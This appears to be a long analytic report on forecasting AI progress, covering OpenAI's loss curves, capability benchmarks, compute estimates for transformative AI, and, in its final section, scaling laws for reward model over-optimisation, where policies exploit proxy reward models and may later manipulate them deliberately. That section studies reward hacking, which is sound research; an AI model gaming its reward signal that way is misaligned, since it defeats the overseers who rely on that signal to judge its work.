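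Both charts plot loss against date, so they do not directly test a scaling law, which relates loss to compute. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see OpenAI's plot with training FLOP on the horizontal axis instead. Suppose that for two years a company trains every model with 10²⁵ FLOP, then trains one with 10²⁶ and, six months later, one with 10²⁷. On the refitted Hoffmann curve, the loss stays at 1.91 for two years and then drops to 1.88 and 1.86. A plot against date would show progress suddenly accelerating, even though all the models lie on one smooth curve of loss against compute that the company could have known in advance. A bend in OpenAI's chart is therefore no evidence that its scaling laws failed. To predict a company's losses over time, outsiders need to know its plans for compute, data and algorithms as well as its scaling law.

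### Explanations for the bend

The most straightforward explanation is that OpenAI caught up after a long stall. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) criticises METR for leaving this explanation out of its report. According to gw, people who follow the industry widely accept that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. In about March 2026 it had a model code-named Spud, which OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition together. By gw's reckoning, GPT-6.2 followed five or six months after Spud. Outsiders usually estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining problems, apply the accumulated research and scale up in a few steps, perhaps overlapping, with compute it already had. gw does not claim that this definitely happened, only that other explanations should have to improve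 on it.

The dates fit a stall in pretraining well. Mowshowitz also observes that OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, after years in which only GPT-4.5 stood out. A stall would exaggerate the acceleration, because it would flatten the line before the bend and steepen the line after it. Averaged over the last two years before the bend and the nine months after it, METR's fitted loss fell by about 0.06 a year, less than three times the old slope.

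This explanation includes two causes, larger runs and a backlog of research, and the published losses are not enough to separate their effects. If it is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up its backlog and spare compute. The internal model has a lower loss than GPT-6.2, so the slowdown had not clearly begun by November, but one more model is weak evidence either way.

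A more worrying possibility is that AI systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors, in which case the acceleration could continue or grow. But most estimates of this effect are far too small to explain a sevenfold change. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that AI makes engineering at AI companies about 1.6 times as fast, but overall progress only 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. The overall effect is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour, researchers also need compute for experiments, and better algorithms account for perhaps 60 to 80% of progress. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judges that AI has made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough for a large acceleration. If the loss had fallen 1.2 times as fast, the slope would have gone from 0.022 to 0.026 a year. Even a doubling, which is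 roughly what METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found for the pace of progress at that company, would give only 0.044.

Even that comparison may be too favorable to AI-assisted research. Each tenfold increase in compute reduces the loss by less than the one before, so steady growth in effective compute should make the loss fall more and more slowly. For the loss to fall seven times as fast, the logarithm of effective compute would probably have to grow more than seven times as fast.

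The timing also fits this explanation poorly. If Spud took three or four months to train, OpenAI must have settled most of its design in 2025. OpenAI's own figures, cited in *Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026), show that its researchers' use of AI rose about tenfold after July 2026, several months after the bend. Lines of code per contributor rose with it, but experiments per researcher barely increased. AI help could have contributed to GPT-6.2 and the internal model, but it is much harder to see how it could have started the trend.

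### Possible errors in the measurement

Critics worry that OpenAI's chart does not correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually divides the same text into fewer, longer tokens, which raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text equally well. For example, if a model's negative log probabilities for a file add up to 900, the loss per token is 0.90 when the file is divided into 1,000 tokens and about 0.95 when it is divided into 950. An uncorrected change would have made GPT-4o and later models look worse than they were, hiding some of the progress since GPT-4. It could have made the old slope too shallow, but it happened in 2024 and cannot by itself have produced a steep fall in 2026.

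The choice of text is a more serious concern. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact, and one criticism is that the test consists of code, which makes up much more of recent models' training data. Patel and Han avoided comparing losses for a similar reason. The small size of the held-out set is probably less of a problem, because every model was tested on the same text, so an unlucky sample would tend to shift all the losses together more than change their trend.

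Ivanov partly answers this in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 open reasoning models on code, web pages and a mixture of other text, adjusting for differences between tokenizers. All the text was written after the models' training data ended. The three sets of losses correlated strongly, and his main result was much the same whichever he used, so a test on code alone is not necessarily badly misleading. But none of these models came from OpenAI's recent series, and losses on individual datasets sometimes agreed less closely. Mowshowitz doubts that the bend is an artefact. That seems right given its size, but the exact ratio of 7.1 is not very reliable.

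### ECI and time horizons

Capability accelerated well before OpenAI's loss did. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise 90% faster in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was hardly moving. METR's time horizons accelerated less, by 40%, in October 2024. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR gives models tasks of many lengths, mostly in software, and fits a curve to their success rates. The horizon depends heavily on the chosen success rate. GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but 25 minutes at 80%, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

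| Measure | Date of the break | Rate after, relative to before |
|---|---|---|
| Best ECI score | April 2024 | 1.9 |
| METR's time horizon | October 2024 | 1.4 |
| OpenAI's loss | February 2026 | 7.1 |

The acceleration of 2024 came mainly from reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, as the comparison of GPT-4o with o3 suggests, so it could not have been seen in OpenAI's loss. To estimate how much progress happens without any fall in loss, Ivanov fitted a linear formula that predicts a model's ECI score from its base model's loss and its release date. It explained 90% of the variation in scores among his 19 models. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The scores of the best open models rose by 13.3 points a year in total, so about half of their progress (52%, with a 95% interval of 35 to 75%) did not depend on a lower loss. Ivanov is unsure whether the same share applies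 to the leading closed models.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined the acceleration more closely by fitting eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checking how well each predicted models left out of the fit. The tests began with the earliest models, predicted the next six months, then added one more model and repeated the process. On ECI, time horizons and an index of mathematics tests, the best forecasts came from two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning models started with a jump and then improved two to three times faster than the rest.

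Several other accelerating curves predicted almost as well on any one measure. The candidates included a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date, so curves that are hard to tell apart over six months can give completely different forecasts for the following decade. A single straight line predicted best on the fourth measure, an index built from a machine-learning test called WeirdML. Models get five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. There were also few early results, so the researchers could have missed an acceleration. They caution that the three measures that sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check answers, and that progress elsewhere may have been slower.

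### Lines drawn before the break

The best model score in Epoch AI's data rose from 127.3 with GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 to 154.0 with Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, or 16.6 points a year. If this was 90% faster than before, the earlier rate was about 8.7 points a year. The table extends that earlier rate from GPT-4 Turbo's score to show how far off a forecaster who relied on it would have been.

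| Model | Date | Old rate extended | Actual ECI | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | December 2024 | 133.3 | 142.3 | 9.0 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 136.1 | 146.8 | 10.6 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138.9 | 150.0 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 141.3 | 154.0 | 12.7 |

A shortfall of 13 points is almost as large as the gap between GPT-4o and o1 on the same scale. Most of it had appeared by the time of o1, only eight months after the break, which supports the idea of a jump followed by a moderately faster trend. The old rate is uncertain because one early model can change the slope considerably, and Epoch AI's range for GPT-3.5's score runs from 104 to 122. A straight line from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 Turbo rises by only 4.2 points a year and would have been 20 points too low for Gemini 3 Pro.

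The error took longer to appear for time horizons. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) calculated in August that horizons had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 135 days in 2025. The next table extends both rates from o3's horizon of 1 hour 32 minutes in April 2025.

| Model | Date | Doubling every 210 days | Doubling every 135 days | METR's measurement |
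|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 14 min | 2 h 44 min | 2 h 17 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 3 h 11 min | 4 h 48 min | 4 h 50 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 4 h 58 min | 9 h 32 min | At least 16 h |

AXRP's *47* (2026), a podcast interview with the METR researcher David Rein, discusses the figure for Opus 4.5, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the one for Mythos Preview. GPT-5 landed almost exactly on the old trend, so someone who checked the forecast in August 2025 would have had little reason to abandon it. Eight months later, the forecast was too low by a factor of at least three. The faster rate was very accurate for Opus 4.5 but was also much too low for Mythos Preview. The comparison favors the old trend, because o3 came out after the break of October 2024 and had already benefited from the faster growth.

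The measurements are also imprecise. METR (2026) reported that on its original set of tasks, the upper limit for Opus 4.5 was about 21 hours, 4.4 times the central estimate. In January 2026 METR more than doubled the number of tasks that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31, which reduced this ratio to 2.3. But it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 and estimated the times for the rest. It also found that the trend depends somewhat on which tasks are in the set, so the figure for Mythos Preview is not strictly comparable with the earlier ones. Anthropic quotes METR as placing that model at the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was reporting that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure even as they rose quickly.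 Time horizons are therefore becoming less useful as models approach the level that alignment planners most want to predict.

### One acceleration per company

The best score at any time belongs to whichever company is ahead, so a trend in best scores can combine the progress of several companies. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of posts begun in 2024, argues that the acceleration of 2024 was specific to OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled when it introduced reasoning models, and the company then set most of the records. Anthropic's rate doubled only in late 2025. Because its models had been improving slightly faster than OpenAI's before either company sped up, Anthropic then caught up and took the lead. On this view, each company doubled its rate once, rather than the whole field doubling its rate twice.

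Epoch AI's scores fit the part of this argument about 2024. OpenAI's scores rose by 4.5 points a year from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by 15.0 points a year from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2. Anthropic's rate barely changed, from 11.6 points a year between Claude 2 and Claude 3 Opus to 13.5 between Claude 3 Opus and Opus 4.5. These rates use only the first and last model of each period, and the early scores are rough, but the contrast between the companies is clear.

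Many people attribute Anthropic's later acceleration to AI agents that help with research. nostalgebraist asks why it should not be the same gain from large-scale reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier, when agents were not good enough to be the cause. The cause matters for forecasts because a company can adopt a new training method only once, whereas help from AI could keep increasing.

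The size of Anthropic's acceleration is uncertain. When the company fitted bent lines to its own ECI scores in spring 2026, placing the bend at Opus 4.5 raised the slope from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, while placing it at Opus 4.6, about ten weeks later, raised the slope from 15.7 to 67.4. With the later bend, the new slope depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview. A straight line fitted to the models up to Opus 4.6 was 5.8 points too low for Mythos Preview but only 1 point too low for Opus 4.7, which Anthropic announced after Mythos Preview.

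dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's later chart of Anthropic's scores in several ways. METR rejects the idea that there was only a one-off jump, and it is confident that compute did not start to grow faster. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos also matches the data well if the slope increases afterwards, but then the new slope is only about 1.6 times the old one. The error bars are wide enough that the whole pattern could be noise. dprkay also suggests that ECI may tend to produce straight lines, because people design new benchmarks in response to what current models can do. If that is true, agreement between ECI and other benchmark-based measures is weaker evidence than it seems.

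### Abilities at a lower loss

Pachocki expects new transformative abilities to appear at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not know which ones. That range corresponds to a perplexity of about 2 on OpenAI's code, compared with 2.46 for GPT-4o.

When OpenAI might reach this range depends almost entirely on which part of its history a forecaster extends. If the loss was 0.88 at the bend in February 2026, it would reach 0.70 in 2034 and 0.68 in 2035 at the old rate, but would pass both levels in the spring of 2027 at the new rate. If the recent fall is mostly a backlog clearing, the date is probably between these extremes, but the chart alone is not enough to narrow it much.

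Someone who knew the date would still not know what the models could do. Mowshowitz quotes a remark by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of efforts to build superhuman AI, that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear where on the chart's vertical axis. This is a little too sweeping if it covers scores on existing tests, since Meta forecast Llama 3's loss and used it to predict the model's ARC Challenge score. The remark seems right for new abilities. Pachocki, for example, gave an expected loss but didn't name an ability that would come with it. If a model reaches 0.69 and turns out to be able to do something important, people can then see where on the axis that ability appeared, but evaluators who want to test for it beforehand have to guess what it is.

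## Estimating the compute at which AI becomes superhuman

Researchers who estimate the compute needed for human-level or superhuman AI have the opposite problem to Pachocki's. They know roughly which abilities they are looking for and have to work out the compute. Some have compared AI training with biology, some have estimated how long a text a model could write that would pass for an expert's, and others have extrapolated trends in task length and research speed. Each method uses some data, but the answer depends mostly on a judgement about what level of some measurable quantity counts as human. The resulting compute ranges are between about 3.5 and more than 20 orders of magnitude wide.

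### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, published the *Draft report on AI timelines*. It estimates the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra used six "anchors", biological quantities that might indicate how much training a mind needs.

The lifetime anchor is the simplest. If a brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to become a capable adult, growing up takes 10²⁴ FLOP. The evolution anchor adds up the computation in the nervous systems of all our ancestors and comes to about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Another anchor assumes a model with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. The remaining three assume a network that computes about as fast as a brain. They differ in the horizon length,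 which is how long the network must act before it finds out whether it did well. For these three,

training compute = FLOP per second of experience × seconds per example × number of examples

Suppose that the network uses 10¹⁶ FLOP per second and needs 10¹⁴ examples. Training then takes 10³⁰ FLOP if each example lasts a second, and almost 10³⁵ FLOP if each lasts a day.

Only the number of examples comes from a scaling law, which relates it to the network's size. Cotra had to judge the horizon length, the brain's speed and the weight of each anchor. Cotra gave the six anchors a combined weight of 90% and assigned the other 10% to the possibility that all of them are too low. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) objects that the resulting distribution spans more than 20 orders of magnitude.

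Cotra combined this distribution with forecasts of spending, hardware prices and algorithms to estimate a date. The median was 2050, according to the documentation for the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which reviews earlier forecasts. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Cotra with predicting the current AI boom. But it judges that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost everything people can, no longer looks likely to take until the 2050s.

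The date may have been wrong mainly because of the other forecasts. Davidson later used the same kind of compute requirement in a model that at first predicted AGI in 2040. Compute and algorithms then improved faster than expected, and according to the AI Futures Project, the model predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s with updated figures. This slightly supports the anchors, though a distribution covering 20 orders of magnitude is very hard to prove wrong.

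### The direct approach

Barnett and Besiroglu wanted to estimate this compute more directly from scaling laws. They assume that if nobody can tell a model's work from an expert's, the model is at least as competent as the expert. They then ask how much of the work a judge would have to see to tell whether the model or the expert produced it, and call this amount the model's k-performance. For example, if a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a chess program from another grandmaster, the program probably plays at about grandmaster level, since most games end sooner.

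For text, k follows from the loss. The reducible loss L − E measures how far the model's predictions are from the true distribution of human text, so it is also the average evidence that each token gives an ideal judge, in units of log odds. A judge who starts with even odds and stops at 90% confidence has reached odds of 9 to 1, or 2.20 in log odds. Such a judge is right nine times in ten, so the average net evidence at that point is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20 = 1.76. Human judges miss much of the evidence, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor S:

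k ≈ 1.76 · S / (L − E)

On the refitted Hoffmann curve, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP has a reducible loss of 0.063. If S is 50, it could pass for human for about 1,400 tokens, or roughly 1,000 words. To estimate the compute for transformative AI, a forecaster reverses the calculation:

1. Choose a task whose automation would be transformative. Epoch AI, which turned the method into an interactive model, chose writing scientific papers.
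2. Choose how many tokens the model must produce without giving itself away. An average paper has about 5,600, but the median of Epoch AI's distribution is about 21,000.
3. Choose the slowdown factor. The median is 53.
4. Calculate the reducible loss that these numbers require.
5. Use the scaling law to find the compute that achieves it.

With 20,000 tokens and a slowdown of 50, the required reducible loss is 0.0044. Reaching it takes about 6 × 10³⁴ FLOP under the original Hoffmann constants and about 3 × 10³² under the refitted ones, a factor of 200 less. Even the lower estimate is almost nine orders of magnitude above Chinchilla's training compute, while the longest documented loss forecast spans four orders of magnitude. The refitted loss floor also has a standard error of 0.03, about seven times the reducible loss that the method needs to predict.

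The judgements matter even more. The token requirement and the slowdown factor came from polls of Epoch AI's staff, and Epoch AI calls the slowdown factor perhaps the most subjective of the parameters. The 15th and 85th percentiles are about 10 and 290 for the slowdown factor, and about 3,100 and 142,000 for the token requirement. If the token requirement is ten times higher, the reducible loss must be ten times smaller, which takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute on the original curve. These two judgements alone therefore give an 80% range about 18 orders of magnitude wide.

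Barnett and Besiroglu call the result a soft upper bound, because a model can be very good at a task without working the way a person does. Epoch AI adjusted for this by moving every estimate two sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, so that 10³⁵ becomes about 10³². It also lowered the probability of values near 10²⁵, because models trained with that much compute had not been transformative. The 80% range probably still spans around ten orders of magnitude. Combining the adjusted distribution with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms gives a median date of 2029 and an 80% range from 2025 to 2084.

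Experiments could reduce some of this uncertainty. Barnett and Besiroglu propose paying volunteers to detect machine-written text as quickly as they can, and checking the method's predictions against the compute that programs needed to master noughts and crosses, chess and Go. Even with better inputs, the method would not estimate the compute needed for superhuman ability, because a model that perfectly imitates scientific papers is about as good as the scientists who wrote them, who are mostly not the best experts in their fields. The method also does not account for reinforcement learning or longer reasoning, which have raised capability with little change in loss.

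### Task length and research speed

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, thinks benchmark trends now give better evidence about AGI than comparisons with the brain do. Its December 2025 model starts from METR's time horizons, the record of how long a task AI can complete, and proceeds as follows:

1. Extend the trend in time horizons.
2. Choose the horizon at which a model could replace a company's entire coding staff. The group calls such a model an Automated Coder. This choice sets the effective compute that the milestone requires.
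3. Forecast the growth of compute, research staff and algorithms, including the speed-up from AI's own help.
4. Estimate how quickly AI then acquires research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, until it can replace all human AI researchers.
5. Estimate how far such a system can improve itself and its successors.

The authors run the model many times with different inputs to get a distribution over dates. They say only some of the inputs have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses. The guess in the second step is especially hard. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, was unsure whether the horizon needed at 80% success was one month or 100 years. If horizons double every four months, those two answers are 3.4 years apart. The predicted date also depends on the shape of the curve. When Kokotajlo replaced a trend that speeds up with a plain exponential,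 the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034.

By August 2026 the group preferred a different measure, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, assume that this factor minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. The factor minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so AI reaches the required speed-up in May 2028. Nobody knows the present speed-up well, though. A value of 1.04, which Kokotajlo treats as something like a lower bound, would move the date to spring 2030, and a value of 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff, would move it to autumn 2027.

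These forecasts are dates, so converting their range to FLOP requires assuming a growth rate for effective compute. If compute grows fourfold and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or a little over one order of magnitude.

| Forecaster, August 2026 | 10th percentile for an Automated Coder | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
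| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo's range corresponds to about 3.5 orders of magnitude of compute. The other two ranges are clearly much wider, but they can't be converted this way because compute could not keep growing at that rate for decades. All three forecasts assume that developers go as fast as they can.

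The central estimates have also moved a lot. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029 in December 2025 and mid-2028 by April 2026. Part of that change came from lowering the threshold. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explain in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo cut the required time horizon from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 was so impressive. By August the median was November 2027, a shift of about two years in under eight months. At twelvefold annual growth, two years is about two orders of magnitude of compute.

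Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) revised their forecast again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, which implies that AI sped up progress about 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of the forecasters' model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026. They now expect AI that can replace all human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 if developers do not deliberately slow down. The methods they tried give median or central dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because several of the methods use the same uncertain estimate from METR, which would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

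| Method | Part with data behind it | Main judgements | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Examples needed for a network of a given size | Choice of anchor, horizon length | Over 20 orders of magnitude |
| Direct approach | Loss at a given compute | Length of text, skill of the judge | About 18, or around 10 after adjustment |
| AI Futures Model, August 2026 | Trends in time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue | Level that counts as an Automated Coder | About 3.5 for Kokotajlo, much wider for the others |

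The third method seems more precise partly because its target is nearer and narrower. An Automated Coder only has to replace programmers, whereas the target of the first two methods is AI that could transform the economy.

### Forecasts that proved too slow

The group's surprise in November was part of a wider pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and things they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

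| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

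Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he did not know whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also did not appreciate that on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as a rise from 10% to 20%.

The largest forecasting error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve an open problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Todd had estimated a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027.

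Errors like these could shift a compute threshold substantially. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, a result that arrives eight months early is reached with about 0.7 orders of magnitude less effective compute than expected, and one that arrives three years early, as Todd calculates for FrontierMath, with more than three orders less. Planners should therefore probably extend their range further below the central estimate than above it.

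This correction has limits. The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check. Todd and most forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP and employment so far. Some forecasts also predicted progress that was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo and Lifland helped write in April 2025, had AI automating coding and reaching superintelligence in 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, their group's estimate was 70 to 90%.

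### The largest training runs

According to Epoch AI, the largest known training run is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 500 times the lifetime anchor. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models grows about fivefold a year. At that rate, starting from Grok 4's release in July 2025, the largest run would reach about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by the end of 2026.

Epoch AI's version of the direct approach measures compute in terms of 2023 algorithms. If algorithms have since become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP is equivalent to about 10²⁹. This is almost six orders of magnitude below the estimate of 6 × 10³⁴, and about three below Epoch AI's adjusted figure of 10³². The ranges around these estimates are so wide that neither gap is much evidence of how close transformative AI is.

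The largest training run also does not necessarily produce the most capable model. Grok 4 used more pretraining data than any earlier model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find it much better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 used 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than a third of Grok 4's compute, though it labels this estimate speculative.

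### Superhuman in one field at a time

By late 2026 the leading models were far ahead of people at some kinds of work and behind them at others. Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that specialised AI systems match or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as who will win an election. Researchers do not yet know how well this skill carries over to other kinds of question, such as what would happen if a certain party won.

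The same generation of models is much less impressive at ordinary paid work. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that six models could not yet automate Epoch AI's work. The 11 test tasks ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. A November report, summarised in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, covered six models, including newer ones. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the two highest ECI scores.

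Performance is similarly uneven within a single model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer tasks. Scores on different tests are not directly comparable, and OSWorld may contain some very awkward tasks. Still, the mathematics result alone would not have suggested that the model failed more than a quarter of the OSWorld tasks.

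People who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about whether it has crossed the threshold. The newsletter Latent Space reported that when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Greg Brockman said AGI had arrived, while Pachocki called the model an automated research intern. Wording also has a large effect in surveys. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for machines that could fully automate every occupation. The median dates are 69 years apart, although the two descriptions seem to require much the same abilities.

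Four definitions of "superhuman" give quite different thresholds:

| Definition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Better than the best experts in at least one field | Already reached |
| Able to replace all human AI researchers | Likely in 2027, according to Lifland and colleagues |
| At least as good as top experts at virtually every cognitive task | 35 to 65% chance before 2028, according to Lifland and colleagues |
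| Much better than the best people at virtually every cognitive task | Possibly years later |

The gap between the second and fourth definitions may be larger than the range alignment planners hope for. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 40% chance that going from an Automated Coder to what the group calls artificial superintelligence (the fourth definition) would take more than three years. Even without acceleration from AI research, effective compute would grow by more than three orders of magnitude in that time.

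A plan to align "the first superhuman systems" has to specify the field. If any field counts, those systems already exist and the methods have to work on them now. If the plan means systems that are superhuman across most cognitive work, methods designed for weaker models may not be safe to use on the systems that come before them. A system could surpass experts at finding security flaws, or at AI research, while still falling short at ordinary office work. The range of compute then has to run from the point where the first dangerous ability appears to the point where AI is superhuman across most cognitive work, and the available forecasts do not locate either point to within an order of magnitude. Developers could instead define the start of the range by measured performance in each field that matters for safety, and use compute forecasts mainly to decide how early to begin testing.

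## How alignment methods perform as models grow

Even if developers knew how much compute would make AI superhuman, they would still need to know whether their alignment methods work at that scale. The main evidence is how each method has performed as models grew. Some methods have improved, some have got worse, and for others the trend depends on the task. Few studies have measured these trends, and researchers have hardly ever used them to predict how a larger model would behave.

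### Optimising against a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback needs far more ratings than people can supply, so developers use people's comparisons of pairs of answers to train a reward model that predicts which answers people prefer. They then train the main model, called the policy, to produce answers with high predicted ratings. But the reward model is only a proxy for what people want. If it has learned that longer answers are usually better, a policy optimised too heavily for its ratings will write answers that are much too long. Researchers call it over-optimisation when the predicted ratings keep rising while the answers get worse.

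Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and used the gold model to check whether the answers had really improved.

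They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the proxy picks the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the policy itself. In both cases, the KL divergence measures how far the result has moved from the starting policy. It is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each answer has become. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gold reward R follows

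R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Roughly, α sets how quickly the reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. R is zero for the starting policy and is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.25 in best-of-n sampling.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | Gold reward |
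|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.82 | 3.58 | 0.38 |

The reward peaks at d = α/2β, which is 2 here and corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Beyond that point, the answers with the highest proxy scores are increasingly ones that the proxy overrates, so the best of 60,000 answers is worse than the best of 10. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moves much further from the starting policy for the same improvement, so KL divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

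Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted later results for up to 60,000. This tested extrapolation only to more optimisation, because the models stayed the same size.

Larger reward models could withstand more optimisation. Over a thousandfold range of sizes, the constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, α could stay fixed while β fell. Two reward models smaller than this range did not fit the trend, and Gao and colleagues left them out because they were barely better than chance. Reward models of every size learned almost nothing from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons.

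The size of the policy matters more for the limited-range assumption, because the policy is the system that would become superhuman. Gao and colleagues compared only two policies, with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started out better and gained less from optimisation. The KL divergence at which gold reward peaked and the gap between proxy and gold scores were almost the same for both. Over this fivefold range, the larger policy therefore exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one did. This is encouraging, but two policies are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may no longer hold once models can.

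Developers can delay over-optimisation by collecting fresh feedback and training a new reward model as the policy changes. Gao and colleagues derived from their curve that k rounds of this would raise the final reward by βd log k, if the constants stay the same in every round and the distances add up. They did not test this prediction. With β at 0.25 and d at 4, four rounds would add about 1.4.

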